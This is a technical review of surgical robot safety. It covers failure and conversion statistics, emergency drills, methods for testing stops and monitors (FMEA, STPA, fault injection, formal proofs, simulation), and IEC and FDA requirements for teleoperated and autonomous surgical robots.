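The FDA collects reports of suspected device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, including 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations over the same period. Teams restarted the robot in 3.1% of the reported events and switched to non-robotic surgery in 7.3%. These percentages cover only operations in which something had already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often a robot fails.

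Dividing the reports by the number of operations does not give a reliable failure rate, because nobody knows what share of failures are reported. Reported malfunctions came to 0.46% of operations, about a sixth of the 3% average in the hospital series. The gap was wider for conversions. The 630 that followed a reported malfunction were 0.036% of operations, compared with 0.9% in the hospital series.

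Only about 2% of the reports were voluntary. Manufacturers and distributors sent the rest, but a manufacturer can report only the problems it hears about. Reporting habits also change. Between 2006 and 2013, the yearly number of reports rose about 32-fold while the number of operations rose tenfold. Alemzadeh and colleagues link part of the later rise to a 2012 change in the manufacturer's reporting practices and to press coverage of robotic surgery. Many reports also lack the detail needed to establish a cause. Those who filed them attributed half of the deaths up to 2012 to the ordinary risks of surgery and gave no cause for nearly a third.

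*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) is the newest analysis and has the same limits. Hsieh and Huang counted 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, when surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. Reported conversions were 21.8 per 100,000 operations, or 0.022%, less than half the rate in the manufacturer's records for 2022. The reported rate for the da Vinci SP, which works through a single cut, was 9.4 times that of the X and Xi. The SP may fail more often, but surgeons may also use it for harder operations or report its problems more thoroughly because it is newer.

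### Robots that cut on their own

The best evidence on autonomous robots is more than 20 years old and much less reassuring. *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) randomly assigned 154 patients to a hip replacement done by hand or with ROBODOC, an early bone-milling robot. Surgeons had to finish 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%) by hand because the system failed. With so few operations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 28%, but even 11% is over 100 times the da Vinci's pooled rate.

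ROBODOC did better in knee operations. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that surgeons at a Frankfurt hospital finished five of their first 100 operations by hand because of technical problems. Switching to manual surgery is simpler in joint replacement than in keyhole surgery because the wound is already open and the surgeon is standing next to it.

The hip trial also revealed a harm that stopping or converting would not have prevented. Among the 61 patients whose operation the robot completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with three of 80 in the manual group. Honl and colleagues blame the dislocations on damage to the muscles around the joint. The robot had positioned the implants more accurately than the surgeons did, so a monitor that checked only the robot's cuts would probably have found nothing wrong.

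There seem to be no comparable published figures for ROBODOC's successor, the TSolution One, or for the mBôs. Adverse event reports on other joint-replacement robots exist, but they have the same flaw as those on the da Vinci. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, 71 of 521 American reports from 2017 to 2021 mention a switch to manual technique, and the reported delays averaged 17.9 minutes. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* examined 140 reports and classified six as problems with a protective measure.

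A new robot will probably fail more often than a mature one. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* cites a study in which the Hugo had technical failures in 14% of operations and the da Vinci in 0.5%. None of the Hugo studies reported patient harm from malfunctions, and a software update in March 2024 addressed many of the faults. The first hospitals to use a new autonomous robot should still plan for a conversion rate closer to ROBODOC's than the da Vinci's.

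### Do emergency drills help?

Teams get much faster with practice. The table includes two earlier studies, by Patki and by Huser, that Hübler and colleagues cite, and one by Shah that Büdeyri and colleagues describe.

| Study | What it timed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübler and colleagues | Arrest to chest compressions | 58 s | 32 s |
| Patki | Arrest to chest compressions | 101 s | 48 s |
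| Patki | Undocking | 86 s | 25 s |
| Huser | Arrest to chest compressions | 71 s | 25 s |
| Huser | Undocking | about 110 s | 40 s |
| Shah | Undocking | 3 min | 40 s |
| Bludevich and colleagues | Decision to surgeon at the bedside | 132 s | 132 s |

Part of the gain comes from repeating the same scenario. Hübler and colleagues provide the best evidence that the gain lasts, because their third drill was unannounced and took place three to five months after the second. But the teams changed between rounds, and there was no untrained comparison group.

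Training seems to improve coordination most. In the Dresden drills, the share of teams that turned on the lights rose from 33% to 100%. Bludevich and colleagues found that two untrained teams missed 10% of critical steps, while four trained teams missed 1%. The trained surgeons reached the bedside no sooner, probably because leaving a console and scrubbing takes about the same time however well people communicate. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* reports that teams cut their time by 55.2% over 20 simulated conversions during prostate removal. Doing tasks in a poor order caused 70% of the errors.

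In Shah's protocol, only the surgeon at the console or the lead anaesthetist may say "Emergency undock". On that command, everyone starts their pre-assigned task at the same moment.

### What changes when the robot was working by itself?

Autonomy could make conversion faster or slower, depending on where the surgeon is. A supervisor does not need to sit at a console, so the surgeon could stand at the table, already scrubbed, and save most of the two minutes it took to get there from the console in the drills. A surgeon who supervises from an office or another hospital loses that advantage. If the connection to a remote surgeon failed, it would be dangerous for the bedside team to follow the rule of waiting for the surgeon's instruction before removing instruments, so someone in the room needs the authority to give that instruction.

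The team may also not know what each instrument is doing. In a teleoperated operation, the surgeon knows which arm is holding a vessel because the surgeon put it there. If the robot placed the arm during an automatic step and then crashed, an assistant could pull out the instrument that was preventing a bleed. A crashed robot cannot send a handover message, so a screen with its own computer and battery should keep a running list of what each instrument is holding and which vessels the robot has clipped or cut. Without this list, it is safest to assume that any closed jaw is holding a vessel until someone has looked.

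Surgeons may also lack practice at finishing an operation by hand. A surgeon who performs 200 da Vinci operations a year will face a conversion due to malfunction about once every five to ten years. At Scalia and colleagues' rate, the same surgeon would convert about five times a year for clinical reasons, which provides some practice. A surgeon who mostly supervises would bring less recent experience to a conversion. Until there is evidence that supervisors keep their skills, hospitals could have a second surgeon on call who regularly does the operation without a robot.

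Existing drills do not appear to cover any of this. *Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery* describes the closest one, in which five teams faced a major bleed and a non-recoverable fault at the same time while removing a tumour from an artificial model. A version for autonomous robots could trigger the fault halfway through an automatic step, with the surgeon away from the table and the screen dark. It could then measure how long the team takes to work out which vessels the robot has already cut.

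## How are stops, monitors and takeovers tested?

Engineers test a safeguard in stages, from analysis on paper to the first patients. The early stages can cover thousands of faults, but under artificial conditions. The later stages are realistic but include too few operations to reveal rare failures. One example to follow through the stages is a protective stop that halts the robot when a tool pushes on tissue with more than 2 newtons of force, the limit on the aortic repair robot in Shanghai.

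### Two ways to look for hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines one component at a time. Engineers list how each part can fail, the effects of each failure, and how it would be detected. In the force-triggered stop, the sensor could freeze at a low reading, its cable could break, or a relay could stick. Teams often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A frozen sensor might score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, while a broken cable, which the software would detect at once, might score 9 × 4 × 1 = 36. The scores are judgements, so they give only a rough ranking.

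FMEA can miss accidents in which every part works. Suppose the force exceeds 2 newtons while the robot is closing a clip. The sensor, software and brakes all work correctly, and the robot stops with the clip half closed.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for accidents of this kind. It starts from the commands that pass between parts of the system and the feedback that comes back. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot that assists with breast imaging. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* adds a fifth, a command that the machine does not follow. Here they are for the command "stop":

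| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | A blade opens a thin vessel with less than 2 newtons |
| Given when it does harm | The robot freezes with a clip half closed |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The software waits for three high readings while the tool keeps pushing |
| Ended too soon or held too long | The stop ends as soon as the force drops, and the robot pushes again |
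| Given but not followed | The software orders a stop, but a brake does not engage |

Engineers then work out how each case could arise. The cause is often missing feedback. If the brake sends no signal back, for example, the software will treat a moving arm as stopped. In the research robot RAVEN II, the safety processor received no feedback from the brakes or motor controllers, although the original specification had required it.

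STPA is a worst-case analysis, so it does not estimate how likely an accident is. It also requires engineers to specify what each part of the system is supposed to do, which is difficult with a neural network. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the steps to controllers that learn by trial and error. For a surgical robot, it makes sense to use FMEA for the hardware and STPA for how the hardware, software and surgeon work together.

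### What a bench test measures

To test the force-triggered stop on a bench, engineers can push the tool against a calibrated force gauge at several speeds and record the highest force. This will exceed 2 newtons, because the tool keeps moving for a moment after the stop triggers:

peak force = force limit + tissue stiffness × stopping distance

The peak force can be estimated by assuming that this stop works as fast as the button on the research platform ARTS, which let the tool travel another 0.72 millimetres at 10 millimetres per second and 7.76 millimetres at 100. In tissue with a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the force would peak at about 2.4 newtons at the lower speed and 5.9 at the higher one. In tissue ten times as stiff, it would reach 5.6 newtons even at the lower speed.

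Engineers should take these measurements with instruments that are independent of the robot. Ge and colleagues measured in two ways how well an ARTS instrument pivots about a fixed point. According to the robot's joint readings, the shaft missed that point by a median of 0.026 millimetres. An optical tracker put the average error at 0.34 to 0.37 millimetres, about 13 times as much. The joint sensors cannot detect bending in the adapter or shaft. The tracker's figure may still understate the error in surgery, because the instrument moved in free air, without a port or tissue pressing on it.

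A monitor needs to be tested both for false alarms and for whether it triggers when it should. ARTS has a collision monitor that halts all the arms if any two come within 20 millimetres of each other. It never triggered while six people used the robot to move small triangles between pegs. That is some evidence that it doesn't raise false alarms, but someone has to steer two arms towards each other to test whether it prevents collisions.

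### Breaking the robot on purpose

In fault injection, engineers feed a system false values or broken signals to see whether its safeguards respond. To test the force-triggered stop, they might freeze the sensor's reading at 1 newton while the tool pushes into a block of gel.

The RAVEN II team used STPA to choose 45 fault scenarios. They altered values at 25 places in the software while the robot replayed a recorded surgical movement, and ran 2,146 injections in all. Most had no visible effect, or crashed the system before it could record one fully. The clearest results come from 23 scenarios in which the team corrupted the surgeon's inputs or the robot's own calculations:

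| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| A check on motor commands caught the fault and triggered an emergency stop | 9 |
| Unintended movement, a collision or a broken cable | 6 |
| The robot hung without doing harm | 4 |
| No effect | 3 |

The published outcomes add up to 22. The stop caught nine of the 15 scenarios that either triggered it or did harm. Because the team chose the faults, these proportions do not predict how often the robot would fail in use, but the tests did reveal gaps in its protection. In one test, a constant false motor command made both arms jump so hard that their drive cables snapped, and each took almost an hour to repair. Nothing in the hardware checked for unsafe motor commands. In another, an instrument overshot its starting position and hit the floor of the surgical field while the robot was setting itself up, a phase that no monitor covered.

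Faults in the communication between software and hardware caused another 17 scenarios in which the robot failed to start, stopped, or ignored the surgeon. Restarting did not help if the fault was permanent, such as a loose cable. The team found a similar case in a 2012 report to the FDA, in which a surgeon lost control of a da Vinci's arms about three and a half hours into a pancreas operation and had to convert to open surgery.

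The testing tool can itself cause failures. The RAVEN II team first injected faults by briefly pausing the program. The robot's main control loop must finish a cycle every millisecond, and the pauses alone made the instruments vibrate. For that loop, the team had to build the faults into the program before running it.

An injected fault is a useful test only if it creates the intended danger. *EAST* (Tian et al., 2026) ran 1,600 fault injections on simulated non-surgical robots, each paired with a fault-free run. It recorded separately whether the robot encountered the danger, broke a safety limit, or failed its task. If the force sensor freezes but the tool never pushes hard, the stop has not been tested, and counting that run as a pass would make the stop look better than it is.

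Injected faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones, as they were for the world-model monitor that Huang and colleagues built. Their work also shows that a learned monitor's test results apply only to the trained copy that was tested. When they trained the monitor four times from different random starting points, it caught 93.4% of failures on average, close to the main version's 95.6%, but false alarms rose from 2.5% to 4.7%. Hospitals would therefore need new test results after every retraining.

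Stops must also withstand deliberate tampering. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) simulates both tampering and accidental faults by corrupting the robot's data.

### Proving that a virtual wall holds

Fault injection covers only the faults that someone thought of. Formal verification covers every possible input with a mathematical proof, but the proof applies to a model of the robot. *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to a skull-base surgery robot. The surgeon and the robot both hold the tool. Before the operation, the surgeon encloses a safe region with flat virtual walls, and the software is supposed to slow the tool near each wall and stop it from crossing.

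The control rule they examined reduces only the part of the tool's velocity that points at the wall:

new speed towards wall = (d / D) × old speed towards wall

Here d is the distance to the wall and D is the thickness of the slow zone in front of it. Halfway through the zone, the tool approaches the wall at half speed but can still move freely parallel to it.

The team wanted to prove that a tool that starts in the safe region stays there, whatever the surgeon does. The proof worked for one wall and a computer that reacts instantly. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) explains a single-wall version for beginners. When the team made the model more realistic, they found two flaws.

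The first was the real controller's delay in responding, which could reach 18.2 milliseconds. A tool moving at 100 millimetres per second covers 1.8 millimetres in that time, so it could cross a slow zone thinner than that before the software reacted. Kouskoulas and colleagues changed the algorithm to predict the tool's path over the next cycle and slow the tool in advance.

The second flaw arose where two walls met at a sharp angle. The software corrected the tool's velocity for one wall at a time, pushing it away from that wall. In a 30-degree corner, a correction of 4 millimetres per second away from one wall adds about 3.5 millimetres per second towards the other. If the software had already corrected for that wall, the tool could pass through it.

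*Provable Safety in Medical Robotics*, a page from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), reports that careful engineering and testing had missed both errors. This is a little unfair to the testers, because the robot's designers had noticed an irregularity at sharp angles but did not know whether it mattered, and the published cadaver experiment used an older rule that slowed the tool in every direction.

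The corrected algorithm goes back to something like that older rule, multiplying the tool's whole velocity by a number between 0 and 1. This can slow the tool but cannot turn it towards another wall. However, it also slows sideways movement whenever the tool is heading for a wall. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the new version safe for any number of flat walls at any angles. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop checked it in 70 minutes.

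The proof assumes that the tool starts in the safe region and that the software responds within the stated delay. The model treats the tool as a single point and its speed as proportional to the surgeon's push, but the real robot relates push to speed in a more complicated way. The proof covers only the algorithm, so a programmer could still introduce a bug when writing it into the robot's software. It also does not cover whether the virtual walls are in the right place on the patient's skull.

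Engineers can then test these assumptions. For example, they can measure the delay on the bench and inject a longer one to see what happens. A similar proof for the force-triggered stop could show that the force never exceeds 3 newtons if the tissue is no stiffer than a stated value and the sensor's error stays within a stated range.

### Can a learned controller be proved safe?

Researchers have tried for several years to verify learned surgical controllers, mostly in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) calculated the probability of unsafe positions for a controller that pulls tissue aside. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023) checked each trained controller for safety violations and kept only those that met every constraint.

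Size is the main obstacle to verifying neural networks. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that a common way of calculating everywhere a robot might go works for networks with hundreds of neurons but is intractable for those with millions. It proposes leaving the large network unverified and proving the safety of a small controller that carries out its plans.

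Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, take a related approach to surgery. They put a control barrier function, the filter that slows a tool as it nears a forbidden zone, between the learned controller and the robot. The filter has to predict how the robot will respond to a command, and it uses a second learned network to do this. To allow for errors in that network, Hu and colleagues make the rule stricter. For a forbidden zone defined by distance, it is roughly

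predicted dh/dt − E ≥ −αh

As before, h is the distance to spare and α sets how fast the tool may approach. E is the largest error in the predicted speed. With an E of 1 millimetre per second, a tool that could otherwise approach at 6 millimetres per second is limited to 5. A second rule keeps the robot close to positions in its training demonstrations, where the predictions should be most reliable.

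Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe, as long as the true error never exceeds a bound, E. But they estimate E from errors they have observed, and a new situation could produce a larger error. Their forbidden zones are fixed spheres and cylinders, and the filter considers only the position of the instrument's tip.

The simulated results were mixed. When a cylinder obstructed a needle-picking task, the filter cut one controller's collision rate from 98% to zero. For a different controller picking up gauze, the rate fell from 75% to 18%. The theorem rules out collisions, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed in the runs with collisions. The filter also sometimes kept the robot from finishing. A controller trained by imitation picked up the needle in 99% of attempts, including those with collisions. With the filter on, it collided in 5% of attempts but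 picked up the needle without a collision in only 12%. A robot that gets stuck halfway through a stitch during an operation needs a separate fallback.

### How far can engineers trust simulated tissue?

Simulation lets engineers repeat dangerous situations without harming anyone. *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (2026) describes software that turns depth-camera recordings of a surgical field into soft virtual organs, so that researchers can screen a controller before trying it on an animal. The software records contact force, which makes it well suited to testing the force-triggered stop. However, the paper reports that the resolution of a virtual organ changed how easily the organ bent, so a stop that triggered at the right depth at one resolution could trigger too early or too late at another.

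*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) argues that even advanced simulators do not realistically reproduce tissue made of several materials, and that physical tests remain essential as the last step. An alternative type of simulator learns from video and generates the next camera image in response to the robot's commands. With *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success rates across four surgical tasks was 0.696, so the simulation accounted for about half of the variation in real results (0.696² ≈ 0.48). It was much better on some tasks than others.

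*SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor, an instrument that holds a wound open, from the surgeon's hand. Eight versions of the system grasped the retractor in 80% to 96% of simulated attempts, but in 22% to 90% of real ones. Removing a mask that picks out the instrument in the camera image lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the real robot. Engineers who relied on the simulation might have dropped the mask as unimportant. A retractor is rigid, so better simulation of soft tissue would probably not have revealed the problem.

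### From gel models to the first patients

Each physical test of the force-triggered stop adds something that the previous one lacked:

| Test | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gel model | The same resistance every time, so engineers can compare results with the stop on and off | Bleeding, breathing and natural variation |
| Removed organ | Real tissue that stretches and tears | Blood pressure and breathing |
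| Live animal | Bleeding and moving organs, which may cause false stops | Human anatomy and disease |
| Surgeons in a simulated emergency | Whether people understand the stop and recover from it | A patient who can come to harm |
| First patients | The whole system in real use | Enough emergencies to judge the stop |

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* explains why cancer surgery is especially hard to test. Tumours in patients are the most realistic, but researchers can only work with people who already have cancer, under strict ethical rules. Cadavers with suitable tumours are rare, and rodents are too small for most surgery. Researchers can breed pigs that develop tumours, or give them artificial ones made from a seaweed jelly. Gel kidneys are less realistic, but a team can cast the same one repeatedly. In a patient, a cut into the tumour may also go unnoticed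 until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. A robot can therefore appear to succeed after making a serious mistake, so tests on animals with tumours need the same examination.

The largest gap is the lack of published tests in which surgeons supervise an autonomous robot through a simulated emergency. The closest work is about checking a robot's alignment. Cho and colleagues describe their earlier experiment on robotic spine surgery, in which people could tell larger alignment errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to be a reliable check.

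A proper test of the force-triggered stop would include runs in which it responds to real danger, runs in which it triggers falsely, and runs in which the sensor fails without warning. Researchers could record how many surgeons notice the failure, how long they take, and how many resume the robot when they should not. Such a study can find common mistakes with few participants. A test with 15 surgeons has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that 10% of surgeons would make, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that 1% would make.

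The first few operations on patients are unlikely to fill this gap, because they may all pass without an emergency, as the four in Shanghai did.

### How many trials would be enough?

If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

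p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The kidney robot and SRT-H each succeeded in all eight trials, so p is about 31% for both. For larger numbers of trials, p is close to 3/n. The table shows how many trials it takes to demonstrate a low failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
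| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The upper limit on the kidney robot's failure risk is 31% per operation, whether we count its eight operations or its 77 successful cuts. Counting cuts gives a limit of 3.8% per cut, which adds up to 31% over the roughly ten cuts in each operation. The per-cut calculation also assumes that the cuts were independent, but they were not, since an error in the software's picture of one kidney could spoil several of them.

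At about 12 minutes per tumour, 3,000 operations on gel kidneys would take 600 hours of robot time. That is expensive but possible, whereas nobody could justify the same number of operations on live animals.

Deliberate stress tests need far fewer trials because they skip the operations in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose the tool pushes too hard in one operation in 100, and the patient is injured only if the force-triggered stop then fails. To keep such injuries below 1 in 1,000 operations, the stop must work in more than nine in ten of these emergencies. Engineers can demonstrate this with 29 staged emergencies without a stop failure, instead of 3,000 ordinary operations without an injury.

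This shortcut assumes that emergencies are as rare as one in 100 operations and that the staged ones resemble those that happen in patients. It also covers only the danger that engineers staged, so a robot that gently clips the wrong duct would pass all 29 tests.

Critics of simulation object that virtual tissue leaves out the failures that matter. For example, an inflamed vessel might tear at 1 newton. If a simulator gives every vessel the strength of a healthy one, the 2-newton stop will work in all 3,000 simulated operations but trigger too late to prevent injury to that patient. Running more simulations would increase confidence in the stop without correcting the error.

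Simulation is weak evidence that a robot's failure rate is low, but it is more useful for finding failures, because even a crude model can reveal a stop that reacts too late or releases too soon. Engineers can vary the strength and stiffness of the virtual tissue far beyond the normal range, find the combinations in which the stop fails, and repeat those tests on removed organs. If the real organs tear at forces that the simulator treated as safe, the team has to correct the simulator and lower the force limit before anyone tries the robot on a patient.

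## What do standards and regulators require?

Regulators require manufacturers to show that a surgical robot stays acceptably safe when something fails, but they mostly let the manufacturer choose the stops, monitors and fallbacks. Standards and guidance cover robots that a surgeon steers in more detail than robots that act on their own. The first edition of the main technical standard had no requirements specific to autonomy, and the FDA's 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots excludes autonomous ones. European Union law requires a way to halt high-risk AI in a safe state, but this requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

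### The safety standard for surgical robots

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, published IEC 80601-2-77 in July 2019 and amended it in 2023. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) describes it as the first safety standard specifically for surgical robots. Chinzei led the working group, but the paper describes the draft, so some details of the final text may differ. An IEC standard binds a manufacturer only where a regulator or a contract requires it, though Chinzei expected many countries to require this one.

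IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019) uses the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment" instead of "robot" because regulators thought "robot" implied that the machine, not the surgeon, was performing the operation. The working group agreed that the surgeon keeps some control or supervision. The standard covers the da Vinci, the Mako and the bone-milling ROBODOC. It does not cover robots that only hand over instruments, so it probably would not cover RoboAssist, the humanoid that fetches surgical supplies, even though RoboAssist works next to an open wound.

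A function counts as "essential performance" if losing it could create an unacceptable risk. For surgical robots, the standard adds two requirements of this kind. No unacceptable risk may arise if the information needed for surgery degrades, or if control of the instruments' motion degrades. These functions may fail as long as the robot then does something safe. For example, a robot may lose its camera picture if it responds safely. But if its jaws are holding a bleeding vessel shut when the picture is lost, the manufacturer would need either a backup picture or good evidence that the team could control the bleeding without one.

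The standard builds on IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, which requires equipment to remain acceptably safe after any single fault. Manufacturers of surgical robots must also consider how the robot interacts with other equipment. Chinzei gives the example of an electrosurgical instrument whose high-frequency current disturbs the robot's control system. Single-fault analysis works less well when a learned controller chooses the wrong duct, because no part has failed.

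IEC defines a protective stop as one that halts motion while the control system stays ready to resume. Either the robot or a person can trigger it, so the supervisor's button on the research platform ARTS would qualify. The stop can also turn off the energy to the instruments, but only "if required" by the manufacturer's own risk analysis. A robot could therefore comply and still leave its cutting current on after a stop, if the manufacturer could justify it. One annex compares protective and emergency stops, and another gives equations for stopping performance and minimum distances. Both annexes are informative, meaning a manufacturer can comply without following them.

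IEC 60601-1 requires that a single action trigger an emergency stop, that the stop create no new mechanical hazard, and that the operator be close enough and quick enough to prevent harm. The last condition is hard to meet with a fast autonomous robot. At 50 millimetres per second, a tool crosses a 6-millimetre margin in 0.12 seconds, before anyone could notice an error and press the button. A manufacturer could not count the button as protection against that error, and would need a lower speed limit or an automatic monitor.

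The standard also changes who may watch the robot. The general standard lets a manufacturer rely on an operator who continuously monitors a movement and can stop it. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon watches the camera picture and cannot see the robot's arms outside the patient. Chinzei explains that an assistant or nurse may therefore take on this role. This makes sense for collisions above the patient, but the assistant may be no more likely than the surgeon to notice a wrong cut inside.

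According to Chinzei, the standard omits test methods for mechanical performance (such as accuracy) and requirements for image guidance, for instruments that have their own standards (such as endoscopes), and for robots with some autonomy. The working group wanted more experience before adding autonomy requirements to a standard that many countries would make mandatory. That was reasonable in 2019, when there were few such robots to learn from, but compliance is therefore little evidence that a robot's own decisions are safe.

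IEC is revising the standard. The scope of the draft, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), includes a note about using other equipment for planning and visualisation during surgery, and excludes equipment for radiotherapy and nuclear medicine. Neither passage is in the 2019 scope, though one or both may date from the 2023 amendment. The draft scope does not mention autonomy. New requirements could appear in the body of the draft, and the text can change before IEC adopts it.

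### Guidance on degrees of autonomy

IEC addresses autonomy in a separate technical report, IEC TR 60601-4-1, which divides autonomy into four functions. The report covers all medical electrical equipment, and manufacturers don't have to follow it. According to IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), the report helps manufacturers manage risk and design usable controls for equipment with a degree of autonomy, and advises writers of future standards.

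The report offers three methods of estimating a degree of autonomy but no way to convert results between them. It also does not assign a risk level to each degree. According to Chinzei, one of the report's most important messages is that risk does not necessarily rise or fall with autonomy.

On this view, autonomy also creates new ways for existing types of hazard to arise, but no new types. A blade can cut an artery whether a person or a program moves it, but when a program moves it, the cause may be that the surgeon had lost track of what the robot was doing. A manufacturer that follows the report would therefore analyse the surgeon's awareness as carefully as the motors and brakes. This is good advice, but a regulator cannot reject a robot merely because its manufacturer did not follow it.

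### How a robot gets onto the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Heather Agler, a deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, sets out the main regulatory routes in August 2026 slides titled *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026).

| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk (class II), with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one |
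| De Novo | Moderate risk, with no similar device | General rules and new "special controls" are enough to manage the risk |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk (class III) | The device itself is safe and effective |

Most surgical robots take the US 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already legally marketed. The new device may use different technology, but the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. An autonomous function can easily raise such questions. If a surgeon has always steered the older device's instruments, nobody has had to ask whether the robot recognises an artery or gives the surgeon enough time to take over.

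Some autonomous functions fit the 510(k) route better than others. Agler's slides include the Maestro, whose software recognises instruments and moves the camera to keep them in view. A mistake gives the surgeon a poor picture but usually hurts no one. The TSolution One and the mBôs also received 510(k) clearance, so a future bone-cutting robot could be compared with them. A robot that removes gallbladders on its own would be much harder to compare with anything already on sale.

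Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's class, so a robot that previously needed only a 510(k) might need a PMA. The slides do not give a level of autonomy at which this happens. Agler advises manufacturers to talk to the FDA early, before an expensive redesign becomes necessary.

The De Novo route may suit a narrow autonomous task best. The FDA sets special controls for the new type of device, which also apply to later devices of that type. The AquaBeam, a waterjet that removes prostate tissue, reached the market this way in 2017, and its special controls include animal tests and physician training. For an autonomous clipping robot, the FDA could require tests in staged emergencies, which would show more about its safeguards than a comparison with a teleoperated robot.

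The American surgeons' society SAGES (2025) rightly argues that device classes suit products with fixed functions but fit poorly when software and hardware form an intelligent whole. However, the FDA also has rules that apply to every class. Since February 2026, its quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to manage risks during design and to check that the finished device meets users' needs. The regulation does not prescribe a particular emergency stop, but an untested one would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

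Agler's list of autonomy's risks closely matches the problems researchers have found. It includes errors that the robot carries out before anyone can interrupt, failure to adapt to unusual anatomy, automation bias, and loss of awareness of what the device is doing. The "possible mitigations" on a later slide are less convincing because all six are tests or studies, such as bench, animal and human factors studies. Testing can show that a surgeon reacts too late, but fixing that requires a slower robot or a better monitor.

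Human factors tests, in which people use a device in realistic conditions, are the most relevant to takeovers. On 28 May 2026, the FDA published final guidance on what information about these tests to submit (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). FDA guidance from 2016 recommends at least 15 participants from each user group for the final test, which is enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones.

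### The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026

The FDA published draft guidance for surgical robots on 24 September 2026 (*CDRH New*, 2026). According to the insurer Medmarc, it appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the agency's device centre (*FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026). Even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers. It describes the evidence reviewers hope to see, but a manufacturer can propose another way to meet the law.

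*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the 50-page draft covers system stability and latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. Several of these topics bear on emergencies. For example, latency affects how far an instrument moves after the surgeon's hand has stopped, and labelling includes instructions for freeing an instrument from tissue when the power fails.

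The draft does not cover autonomous robots or remote teleoperation, which it defines as steering from a console outside the patient's operating room. The FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to both. Tests of latency and position control should apply fairly well to autonomous robots, since an autonomous arm also has to reach the positions its software commands. But a test in which a surgeon steers the robot throughout cannot show whether that surgeon could take over from software.

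The draft's scope could also be unclear for robots that automate part of an operation. Medmarc describes the robots it covers as teleoperated systems under a practitioner's direct control or supervision. A robot that sews a row of stitches while a surgeon watches is supervised, but it is also autonomous while it sews. If a manufacturer adds automatic suturing to a teleoperated robot through a software update, the guidance might apply to the robot before the update and only partly after it. Defining the scope by whether the surgeon or the robot controls each movement would settle most such cases.

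Industry groups have asked the FDA to make its draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices more flexible. The trade association AdvaMed wrote on 23 November that the guidance should be more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Struck (2026), in *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that other comments asked the agency to limit its cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and address animal testing and simulation.

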